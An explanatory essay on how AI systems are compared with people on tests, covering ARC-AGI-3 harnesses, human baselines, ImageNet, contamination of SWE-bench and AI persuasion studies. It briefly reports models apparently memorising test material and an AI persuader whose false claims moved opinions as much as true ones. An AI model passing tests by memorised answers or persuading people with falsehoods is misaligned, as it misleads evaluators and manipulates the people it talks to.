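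Hinton credited the explanation to Thomas Bayes, whose theorem describes how evidence should change a belief. The more a learner can rule out in advance, the fewer examples it needs. Suppose one of 1,000 equally plausible rules is correct and each example eliminates half of those remaining. A learner that starts with all 1,000 needs about ten examples, while one whose experience has already narrowed them to four needs two, even though both use each example equally well. Hinton saw no reason why a digital system could not acquire as much prior knowledge as a person.

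The argument is sound, but it covers only the last stage of learning. The model in Hinton's comparison had already been trained on trillions of words, and his reply does not reduce that number. He also claimed only that the difference had shrunk, and cited no experiment.

A series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 comes close to the test he described. Each puzzle in the first set, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, and about five minutes on the harder ARC-AGI-2 from 2025. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 solved 97.5% of ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% of ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

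This supports Hinton's conclusion more than his explanation. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that models with pretraining alone still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Scores rose only when developers got models to reason at length before answering. Extensive prior knowledge was not enough without a way to apply it to unfamiliar problems.

The foundation also suspects that the puzzles were no longer new to the models. One Google model used the test's own code for colours, in which 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither the code nor the test. A developer can also have a model generate millions of puzzles of the same type, solve them and train on the solutions. A model that has practised this way is no longer doing few-shot learning in the same sense as a person playing for the first time.

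### Learning a game without instructions

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to be harder to prepare for. It consists of 135 simple video games, and the 110 that count for official scores are not public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games have no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to experiment to find out what the objects do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

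The score measures how much experience of the game a player needed. For each level that an AI completes, the basic formula is

score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the number a typical successful person took. An AI that matches the person gets 100%. One that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and an AI that beats the person gets a limited bonus, although no game can score above 100%.

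To set *h*, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time. For each level, it used the median number of actions among those who finished. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten had completed every level, which is all it means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. Many testers gave up or ran out of time, and the baseline excludes them on the levels they did not finish. An AI that scores 60% is therefore less efficient than the people who succeeded, but it may well do better than the average person who tried the game.

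The models available at launch scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37% under the original rules, which used the second-best of the ten testers as the baseline. After the foundation revised the rules in April, the best of the launch models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in the summer. The model it replaced, released three months earlier, had scored 0.43%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called the new score scandalously bad compared with people's and scandalously good compared with the previous model's. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

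### One model, two scores

On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a different harness. The standard one is deliberately bare. After each move the model loses its private reasoning and keeps only the notes it has chosen to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the older parts of a long session instead of dropping them. The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* show how much this mattered:

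| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra did far better with its memory intact and its reasoning effort set to none than at maximum effort without that memory. On games it solved both with and without the adapter at the same setting, Astra was more than three times as fast with the adapter and used about half as many tokens.

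In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar gain for GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached 38.3% with both features switched on. That is nearly five times its official score of 7.8%, rather than the three times in the title, so the company was probably comparing different sets of games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings that every customer can use but ruled out harnesses made for the test.

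The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models because the conditions are the same for all of them. A comparison between a model and a person seems fairer with the adapter, because the human players didn't have to forget their reasoning after every key press and rely on written notes. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

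The harness described in *OPINE-World* (2026) also needed fewer actions than people. It has a language model write its theory of each game as a program and then choose moves that test that theory. On six public games that a simpler system had failed to beat, it took 2,578 actions in total, compared with 3,994 for people, and it needed fewer than people on five of the six. This is weaker evidence than Astra's result because the public games are easier and anyone building a harness can study them first.

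### What the game scores count

An action count favours a player who thinks for a long time before moving. Reasoning doesn't lower the model's score, while every key a person presses to see what happens counts against them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) observes that the formula penalises exploration heavily because it squares the ratio. The human testers had little reason to save actions, since they received a fee for attending and five dollars for each game they solved, however many moves it took. A successful attempt typically lasted about eight minutes.

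Astra learned from less experience of the games than people did, but it cost much more. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

It is harder to establish whether the games were new to the model. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and The Decoder suggests that practice on similar puzzles could explain part of its improvement. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over the previous Opus on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than its predecessor. This is limited evidence from one person's test of a different model from Astra, but it fits Sutskever's complaint that models generalise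 worse than people do.

People also bring experience of games with them. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the 25 public games and compared their 144 successful runs with models' play. One player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it and dropped the idea. Players drew on such outside knowledge in about 26% of the human runs, and models in 22% of their successful ones. People correctly described 4% of a game's mechanisms before seeing them work. For five combinations of model and harness, the figure was between 7% and 11%, which suggests that the models' prior expectations about such games are at least as useful as people's.

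People and models also seem to learn somewhat differently. In half of the human runs, the player at some point described a mechanism only roughly, for example noting that an enemy follows the player but not working out its delay. Models did this in 14% of their successful runs, and often recorded exact coordinates and timings instead. People more often tried things with no particular hypothesis in mind. Some of this contrast may come from comparing people's speech with models' written records, and the study has no unsuccessful human runs. People and models each later corrected about three-quarters of their false beliefs about the rules (11 of 15 for people and 451 of 593 for models).

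By October, Liu and colleagues treated the public games as practically solved by models with good harnesses, and proposed tests with rules that contradict familiar expectations. A score of 99.9% on the semi-private games also leaves later models almost no room to improve. ARC Prize itself says the games are limited because their rules never change and each has a fixed goal.

### Learning that lasts

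Everything Astra learned in a game was in its notes and working memory, and its weights did not change. Continual learning is a different problem, in which a system acquires lasting knowledge while in use and keeps the knowledge it already had.

The difficulty is interference, as in the bear's network, where correcting the sound damaged the prediction of the smell. This does little harm in pretraining because the examples are mixed, and later ones repair the damage. But if a company then trains the model only on its own contracts, each update changes the weights to reduce errors on contracts, including some weights that also help with chemistry or Portuguese. Without examples of chemistry or Portuguese to correct those changes, the model gets worse at both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

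Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old material in with the new, or by training only a small set of extra weights. But somebody has to choose the material, run the training and check what else has changed, so companies usually leave a model's weights alone while customers are using it and give it other ways to retain information.

Notes can replace a good deal of learning. A model can write down a customer's preferences, the rules of a game or a plan for tomorrow, and read them again when needed. A long context, meaning the text a model can take into account at one time, preserves details that nobody thought to note. But *ARC-AGI-3* warns that keeping every picture from its tests soon exhausts a model's context. One picture has 4,096 cells, so a record of 1,000 moves would contain about 4 million numbers. Condensing the record saves space but may lose something that matters later.

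Notes also work badly for skills that are hard to put into words. In the humanoid robot test, notes and code from five practice attempts were not enough to get any laundry into the washing machine. When a person practices, the connections in their brain change, even for skills that nobody could write down.

ARC-AGI-3 gives the best recent comparison of this kind of memory with people's, though only over short periods. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with its own notes and 98.6% with the fuller memory. This suggests that its notes left out something important even in sessions that people finish in minutes, while the fuller memory was enough for it to match or beat people. The score does not separately measure what a player learns in one game and uses in the next. The human testers played about nine games in a session, and any improvement along the way would count only through better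 results in the later games.

Feng and Frank provide some evidence of how a model with fixed weights performs over months. They took networks trained on recordings from one child's home and tested them on recordings the family made later. Six to twelve months later, the networks still predicted that home's speech better than networks trained on other homes, but their advantage shrank by about 0.04 bits per word each month. The families had new things to talk about, and presumably the children were learning the words for them. Feng and Frank caution that they cannot separate the effect of the children growing older from that of time passing. The networks were also tiny and had no notes to draw on, so their rate of decline is only weak evidence about a large model with a good memory system.

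### Which version of the claim survives

The claim that people learn from less experience holds up best for learning from scratch. After reading 100 million words several times, the best BabyLM network still fell short of adults on grammar that children master with about half as many words, and it had learned little of the other things a five-year-old knows. Part of the child's advantage may come from evolution and from having a body that can see and touch things, so the brain's learning procedure may not explain all of it. Even so, a network starting from scratch needs more text than a child does to reach the same skill.

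The claim that people learn from less experience than machines no longer holds in general for new tasks on a screen with fixed rules and a clear end. Astra learned most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer moves than the people who completed them. Hinton was right that a fair comparison would look very different from the old one, and the result went further than he had claimed in 2023. The robots' five practice attempts showed that the result does not extend to physical tasks, and it is unclear from the Witness results how well it holds for games with very strange rules.

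Over months on a job, people probably still need less experience than models, though this is an inference from how the systems work. A new employee hears a correction once, connects it with other things that have gone wrong and does the work differently from then on, usually without writing anything down. A model with fixed weights retains the correction only if it is preserved in its notes or context. Eight-minute games are a poor test of this difference. A better test would give a person and a model the same unfamiliar job and the same feedback, then count how often each repeated, in the sixth month, mistakes that had been corrected in the first.

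## How tests against people are built, and how they mislead

Anyone who tests a model against a person has to choose the person and decide how much training and pay that person gets, how long each side has, which tools both can use, what instructions to give and how to score the answers. Any of these choices can change which side wins.

### Which people, with which tools

Researchers took 195 questions that doctors had answered on a public Reddit forum and put them to ChatGPT. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, uses the study as an example of a weak opponent. The doctors were replying to strangers on a website, so the result is little evidence of how they would do with a patient in front of them, though it may show which answers a Reddit user would prefer.

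*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from a Google DeepMind team, recommends choosing people more systematically, using a large sample of adults who have finished secondary school and are representative of the population. They should get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the AI, and the result should be the percentage of them that the AI outperforms.

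This suits claims about human abilities in general, but not claims about a profession. A model could read X-rays better than 95% of adults and still be worse than every radiologist, because radiologists make up far less than 5% of adults.

The tools people are allowed to use can affect a test's result as much as their expertise. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 304 difficult cases from a leading medical journal. An AI system diagnosed at least 80% of them correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the physicians were generalists, and the testers did not let them use a search engine or consult colleagues, as most doctors would with a baffling case. The testers were also linked to Microsoft, whose system they were testing. The test does show that the system knew more about rare diseases than an unaided generalist.

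Even identical test conditions can favor the machine. People get tired, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, while an algorithm can repeat a task any number of times without getting worse.

### Weak baselines in language tests

The human baseline, people's score on a test, often gets much less attention than the machine's score. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how researchers had produced the baselines for two well-known language tests, SuperGLUE and SQuAD. The best systems beat people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. Machines also beat people on SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages.

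The baselines turned out to be a patchwork:

| Task | What people answered | Hourly pay | How answers became a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | 300 of 1,400 questions | Not given | Average of individual scores |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 500 of 3,000 questions | $17 | Majority vote of five people |
| Questions about several sentences | All 166 items | Not given | Majority vote of four people |
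| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 100 questions, about 3% | $23.75 | Majority vote of five people |
| SQuAD, first version | All test questions | $9 | One person's answer checked against other people's |

On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a sample of the questions that the machines answered. On the yes-or-no questions, for instance, people scored 89% on a sample of 100. The 95% margin of error on that score is about

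1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.06,

or six percentage points either way. The highest score among the five leading systems was 92.4%, only 3.4 points above the people. With so few questions, nobody could tell whether the machine was better or the people had drawn a slightly harder sample.

Low pay and a fast pace may also have lowered some human scores, since they give workers little reason to read a passage twice. On another SuperGLUE task, 2,257 online workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour. SQuAD's workers were advised to answer five questions every two minutes.

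Some choices favored the human side, though. A majority vote cancels out individual mistakes, so it usually scores higher than any one person who voted. In the grammar test used for the BabyLM networks, pooling the answers raised the human score from about 90% to 96%. A machine that scores just below such a baseline may be better than nearly everyone who contributed to it.

The answer key can be wrong too. One passage in SuperGLUE says that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. A careful reader loses the point, but a network trained on thousands of similar questions may pick up the quirks of the people who wrote them and get it without understanding the passage. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular exam-style test for language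 models, have errors in their answers. When two scores are both above 90%, that many errors can easily determine which is higher.

Even when a test's answer key is correct, the human baseline depends on which mistakes are counted. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, experts with doctorates scored 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognised as their own slips. Either figure is a reasonable baseline, but a model scoring 70% would be above one and below the other.

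### The 5.1% error rate on ImageNet

The best-known claim of this kind concerns the ImageNet challenge, in which a program had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, from household objects to dog breeds. The organisers allowed it five guesses per photograph and counted the answer as correct if any guess matched the official label.

The challenge's organisers tested two people to measure human performance. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that one practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 with an error rate of 5.1%, while the other practised on 100 and then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%.

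The organisers compared both people with GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 challenge. Their counts imply that GoogLeNet got about 6.8% of the first person's images wrong and 5.8% of the second's. It did worse than the first person but much better than the second. The better human score, 5.1%, became the widely cited figure for human-level vision.

In early 2015 a team led by Kaiming He reported a network with a lower error rate than the human one, and put "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in the title of its paper. Sutskever, who had helped build the winning network of 2012, recalled such claims at the MIT panel that CBMM recorded in 2023. He said the networks were "obviously not superhuman" at the task, and asked how that could be.

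By then, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) had supplied much of the answer. One problem was the scoring. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so when five guesses are allowed, a program that can recognise a turtle but not tell the kinds apart can name all five and be right every time. Allowing only one guess can instead penalise correct answers. One picture shows a bride and groom in front of a fence, but its only official label is "picket fence", so a person or program that answers "gown" is marked wrong.

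Shankar and colleagues therefore identified every correct label for each picture. They collected the answers that 72 networks had given for about 40,000 images, and three of the researchers judged each of the more than 180,000 distinct answers right or wrong. They wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and asked a dog-show judge for help with difficult dogs. About a fifth of the images had more than one correct label. Other counts are higher. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites a study that found several labels in 40% to 60% of the images it sampled.

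The human side was also much better prepared. Five of the researchers practised on a set of 3,000 images, with special drills on dogs, monkeys and insects. They then labelled 2,000 test images, with the guide and 100 example pictures of each category to consult. Half the test images came from the original collection. The other half came from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, who had gathered new photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could. These were the results, counting any correct label:

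| | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

The best network of 2020 beat two of the five people on the original images but lost to all five on the new ones. The new photographs were no harder for people, whose scores each changed by no more than one percentage point, but the network's score fell by almost six points. All five people also scored 3 to 9 points higher than the networks of early 2015, when claims of superhuman vision began.

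People and networks also made different mistakes. All five people misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks misclassified the same 27 images, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup and a nail. On objects alone, the best person scored over 99% on both sets of images, and the best network scored 95% and 89%. Without the dogs, the people's scores on the original images rose by an average of 1.9 points, and the best network's score rose by about half a point. Dog breeds, which few people learn to tell apart, had therefore lowered the people's scores more than the network's.

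The rematch somewhat favoured people. The five labellers helped to write the answer key, and three of them had seen the test images more than six months earlier. The researchers took precautions, such as hiding who had given which answer when they made their final corrections to the key. Person E, who had never seen the images before, got the best score on the original ones. The labellers also spent a median of 26 seconds per image, and as long as 40 minutes on one. Someone who only glanced at the images would do far worse. The experiment shows what motivated people can achieve with weeks of practice, but it tested machines from 2020, so it can't show who would win today.

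### Performance and competence

Even a carefully run test records only what a system does on one occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains why this matters, using a distinction from linguistics and child psychology. Competence is what a system knows or can do, while performance is what it does in a given situation, where other limitations may get in the way. For example, infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, as if the floating surprised them. They seem to know something about gravity that their poor motor control hides.

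Some tests hide a machine's competence in the same way. Image networks trained on ImageNet became notorious for labelling meaningless patterns as familiar objects. One classified a jumble of striped bars as a crossword puzzle, and many researchers took this as proof that networks see nothing like people do. But the network had to choose one of its fixed labels, so it couldn't answer "grey bars on a swirling background", as a person might. Firestone and a colleague put people under a similar restriction by showing them the patterns and a short list of labels, such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel" and "starfish". People tended to pick the network's label more often than chance would predict, which shows that the original comparison had exaggerated the difference. The result doesn't show that the network sees as people do, and picking from a few labels is easier than picking from 1,000.

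The choice of pictures can also put a machine at a disadvantage. In another study that Firestone describes, people recognised small pieces of photographs almost perfectly until the pieces shrank below a critical size, when they suddenly failed. Networks got worse gradually, which the researchers took as evidence of a fundamental difference. But the researchers had selected the pieces by testing people. When Funke, Borowski and colleagues selected pieces by testing networks instead, the networks failed just as suddenly (*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, 2021).

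Tests that use fast-moving video games can overstate a program's skill at strategy. Some programs that beat the best human players could see the whole map at all times, while a person sees one part of it and has to remember the rest. They could also calculate and react faster than any person can. A win under those conditions shows that the program is better at the game as the testers set it up, but it is much weaker evidence that the program is a better strategist, which is what people usually conclude. A fairer test would restrict the program's view and slow its reactions, then measure how much of its lead remained.

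The distinction can become an excuse, because people can always blame a failure on some circumstance. The remedy is to remove the supposed obstacle and test again. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might be only because their throats are the wrong shape. So researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much more likely that the difference between chimpanzees and people was real. The two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 gave the opposite result for GPT-6 Astra. It scored higher with the harness that kept its memory intact, so the lower score had understated what it could do.

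### Two hours or thirty-two

The time limit can determine whether people or machines score higher on a test. RE-Bench, published in 2024, compares human experts with AI agents on research engineering, the work of building and improving AI systems. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take many steps by itself, such as writing code, running it and reading the output. According to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by Margondai and colleagues, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when each side had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when each had 32.

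Speed probably explains the first result, since an agent can write and test a program while a person is still reading the problem. The second result suggests that people went on finding improvements after the agents had run out of useful ideas. Agents of that period could also get stuck in loops of mistakes. In Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a small business over a long period, every model tested had some runs in which it never recovered from such a loop.

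Both results are valid, but the first matters to a company that wants a rough prototype within a few hours, and the second to one that wants the best possible program by the end of the week. A headline that gave only one result would mislead readers, even though it was accurate.

Newer models can keep going for much longer than the agents of 2024. METR, the research organisation that built RE-Bench, also estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Margondai and colleagues estimate that time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, about the longest its tasks could reliably measure. Today's agents would therefore probably keep their lead well beyond two hours. Time horizons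 don't show whether they would still lead at 32 hours, because they don't come from a contest in which both sides have the same time to improve a score.

It also depends heavily on the 50% success rate in its definition. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that METR's data fit a simple model in which the chance of success halves with every additional horizon's worth of work. If the horizon is *h* hours, the chance of completing a task of *t* hours is

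2^(−*t*/*h*).

With a horizon of 16 hours, this gives an 80% chance of success on tasks of about five hours and a 99% chance on tasks of about 14 minutes. The 99% figure is a large extrapolation from the model, but it shows how a system that looks like a capable colleague by one standard can need constant checking when the work demands higher reliability.

### Average play and worst-case play

Averages also don't show where a system fails. At the MIT panel, Hassabis said that AlphaGo, his company's program for the board game Go, was better than the world champion but could still be made to do "weird things" in situations unlike those it had trained on. He called such systems lumpy, with big holes in their knowledge. Human players have beaten other top Go programs by exploiting such a hole with an unusual strategy that a competent human would have seen through.

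A program can be that strong and that weak at once because ordinary opponents don't look for its weaknesses. Suppose a program plays superbly except in one type of position, which comes up in one normal game out of 1,000. It will beat champions almost every time. But an opponent who knows about the weakness can steer towards that position in every game, and the program's average against champions is useless for predicting how it will do against that opponent.

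This flaw hardly matters in Go, and Hassabis said there was no point in fixing it just for the game. It matters a great deal in a system that screens payments for fraud, because criminals will search for whatever the system misses.

Altered images can fool people too. Firestone describes an experiment in which researchers altered a photograph of a cat until several networks, fitted with a simulated human retina, classified it as a dog. People who saw the picture only briefly also called it a dog. Searching for a machine's failures is far easier than searching for a person's, because a computer can test millions of inputs on a network and nobody will sit through millions of trials. Some of the apparent difference between the worst-case performance of people and machines may therefore reflect how hard researchers have looked.

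### Questions the machine has seen before

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. One well-studied case is SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real faults in public software. Researchers gave models only the written description of a fault and asked which file contained it. The models named the right file far more often for projects in SWE-bench than for other projects. A good description sometimes makes the file's name guessable, but that should help about equally with both groups, so the difference suggests memorization. Margondai and colleagues also cite an estimate that leaked solutions and weak checks inflated success rates severalfold.

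OpenAI examined a more carefully checked version, SWE-bench Verified, and announced in February 2026 that the test was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. The company found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that in at least 59.4% of them, the automatic checks rejected correct solutions. Together, these faults let a model pass by reproducing the official repair from its training data, while one that works out a different and equally good repair may fail.

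New questions are the obvious way to check for contamination, but a lower score on them doesn't prove it. When Recht and colleagues tested networks on their new photographs, accuracy under the usual scoring fell by 11% to 14%. If years of competition had tuned the networks to the old test images, the newest networks should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but they gained more. The networks had improved at recognising pictures, though they were still more sensitive than people to small changes in how the pictures were collected.

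Keeping questions new has also become harder. Hinton told the MIT panel that before GPT-4 could search the web, he could log off, log on again and try a slightly different version of a question. He expected such experiments to become very hard, because a model could read online discussions of them. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping test questions private. They also want an independent party to check the questions and results, because secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to spot a bad answer key.

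### Questions for any claim that AI "beats humans"

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. Few headlines include these details, but they are the right place to start with any claim that a machine has beaten people:

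- Who were the people, how many were there, and do they do this kind of work for a living?
- Did they have enough practice, time and pay to do their best?
- Did both sides get the same questions, instructions and tools, and if not, which side gained?
- Is the human score one person's result, an average or a majority vote, and how large is its margin of error?
- Who checked the answers, and could a good answer count as wrong?
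- Could the model have seen the questions, or close copies of them, in training?
- Would the winner change with a longer time limit or a fresh set of questions?
- How bad are the machine's worst mistakes, and has anyone tried hard to find them?
- Which model took the test, and when?

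## What current tests show: where AI leads and where people lead

As of late 2026, the best AI systems beat people on many tests of short problems with clear answers. They also do better than people at some things few expected of machines, such as persuading strangers to give money to charity. People still lead at hearing details that words don't capture, and probably at computer tasks that take hundreds of steps.

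Much of the new evidence comes from studies of very different skills. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with professional persuaders. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIL*, tested how well models understand sound. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of office work at a computer. OSWorld 2.0 tasks take a person about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026).

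| Task and date of the AI result | People | AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA), December 2024 | 65%, experts with doctorates | 87.7%, OpenAI's o3 | Margondai and colleagues |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | Gold-medal standard, the best secondary-school students | 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score, Google's Gemini Deep Think | Margondai and colleagues |
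| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2), July 2026 | 62% of 13,405 attempts by test participants | 90.4%, Claude Opus 5 | Margondai and colleagues for people, The Decoder for AI |
| Unfamiliar video games (ARC-AGI-3), September 2026 | Typical number of moves by members of the public who finished a level | Fewer moves on 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra with its memory preserved | ARC Prize |
| Changing opinions in a typed chat, 2026 | 9.7 points, elite debaters after coaching | About 14 points, several models | Hackenburg and colleagues |
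| Raising money in a typed chat, 2026 | 6.6 pence of each £1, professional canvassers | 21.3 pence, Claude Opus 4.6 | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Long office tasks (OSWorld 2.0), August 2026 | Median completion time of about 1.6 hours | 21.2% completed in full, Qwen-CUA-Max | *Qwen-CUA* for AI, *LongHorizon-Harness* for people |
| Perceiving sounds, 2026 | Better than all 26 models, 24 participants | 62.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Jin and colleagues |

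The AI figures come from different models, so the table doesn't describe any single system.

### Short problems with clear answers

AI has often gone from well below expert level to above it within a year or two. When GPQA appeared in late 2023, the best model scored 39%, far below the experts. About a year later, o3 scored more than 20 percentage points higher than the experts.

In mathematics, two Google systems reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad with 28 points, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took days. In 2025 Gemini Deep Think worked from the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contestants' time limit. Margondai and colleagues give this result more weight than most because the marks were officially certified and the problems were new. Companies usually grade their own models, often on questions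 that have been public for years.

The people in that comparison are very gifted teenagers. GPT-6 Astra can now solve some research-level problems, but it is hard to say how people would score on them. A mathematician might solve none outside their own field and need weeks to solve one within it.

### Persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. A persuader's effect is how much more the average rating moved than it did in the control group.

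| Persuaders | Number | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | Several models | 13 to 14, depending on the experiments combined |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the experiments with crowd workers and debaters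 had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Even then, its conversations had more exchanges, 6.4 against 4.7, so each of its messages may have been less persuasive than a debater's.

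The researchers think the long messages worked because they contained more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive. But slowing the AI changed its pace, message length and number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Accuracy seemed to matter little. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

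In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was about 15 pence larger, or more than three times the canvassers' effect. The ratio is less reliable than the difference because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

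Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

The result covers only typed conversations between strangers, with paid volunteers as participants. A canvasser who is good at reading faces can't use that skill there. In this setting AI does better than the best people tested, but no better when limited to their typing speed. The lead is real, because nobody outside an experiment will slow the AI down, but it is not evidence that the AI understands people better than a champion debater does.

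### Long tasks at a computer

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests systems on 108 office tasks on a real desktop. It describes earlier tests of computer use as mostly short and narrow. The new tasks involve several programs, realistic files and specialised software, and an automatic check examines the result in detail.

The test has a strict score and a partial score, and they give very different impressions. The strict score counts a task only if everything is right at the end. Qwen-CUA-Max, a model with more than a trillion weights, completed 21.2% of the tasks by this standard. The partial score also gives credit for correct intermediate results, and on this the model got 53.3%. The completed tasks account for 21.2 of those points. The other 32.1 are spread over the 78.8% of tasks that it failed, so it typically got

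32.1 ÷ 78.8 ≈ 41%

of the way through a task it failed, measured by the credit available. For a customer who needs a finished report, the strict score is the better guide. The partial score is more useful for telling whether a new model has improved.

Long tasks are hard to complete because small risks of error add up. If a system has a 90% chance of getting each of a task's ten parts right, independently of the others, its average partial score is 90%, but its chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Qwen-CUA-Max took an average of 207 steps per task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists causes of failure on OSWorld 2.0, including losing track of the task's restrictions, losing information found along the way and failing to check the result. For example, an agent filling in expense claims might forget a spending limit it read 100 steps earlier, or not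 notice that the last file didn't save.

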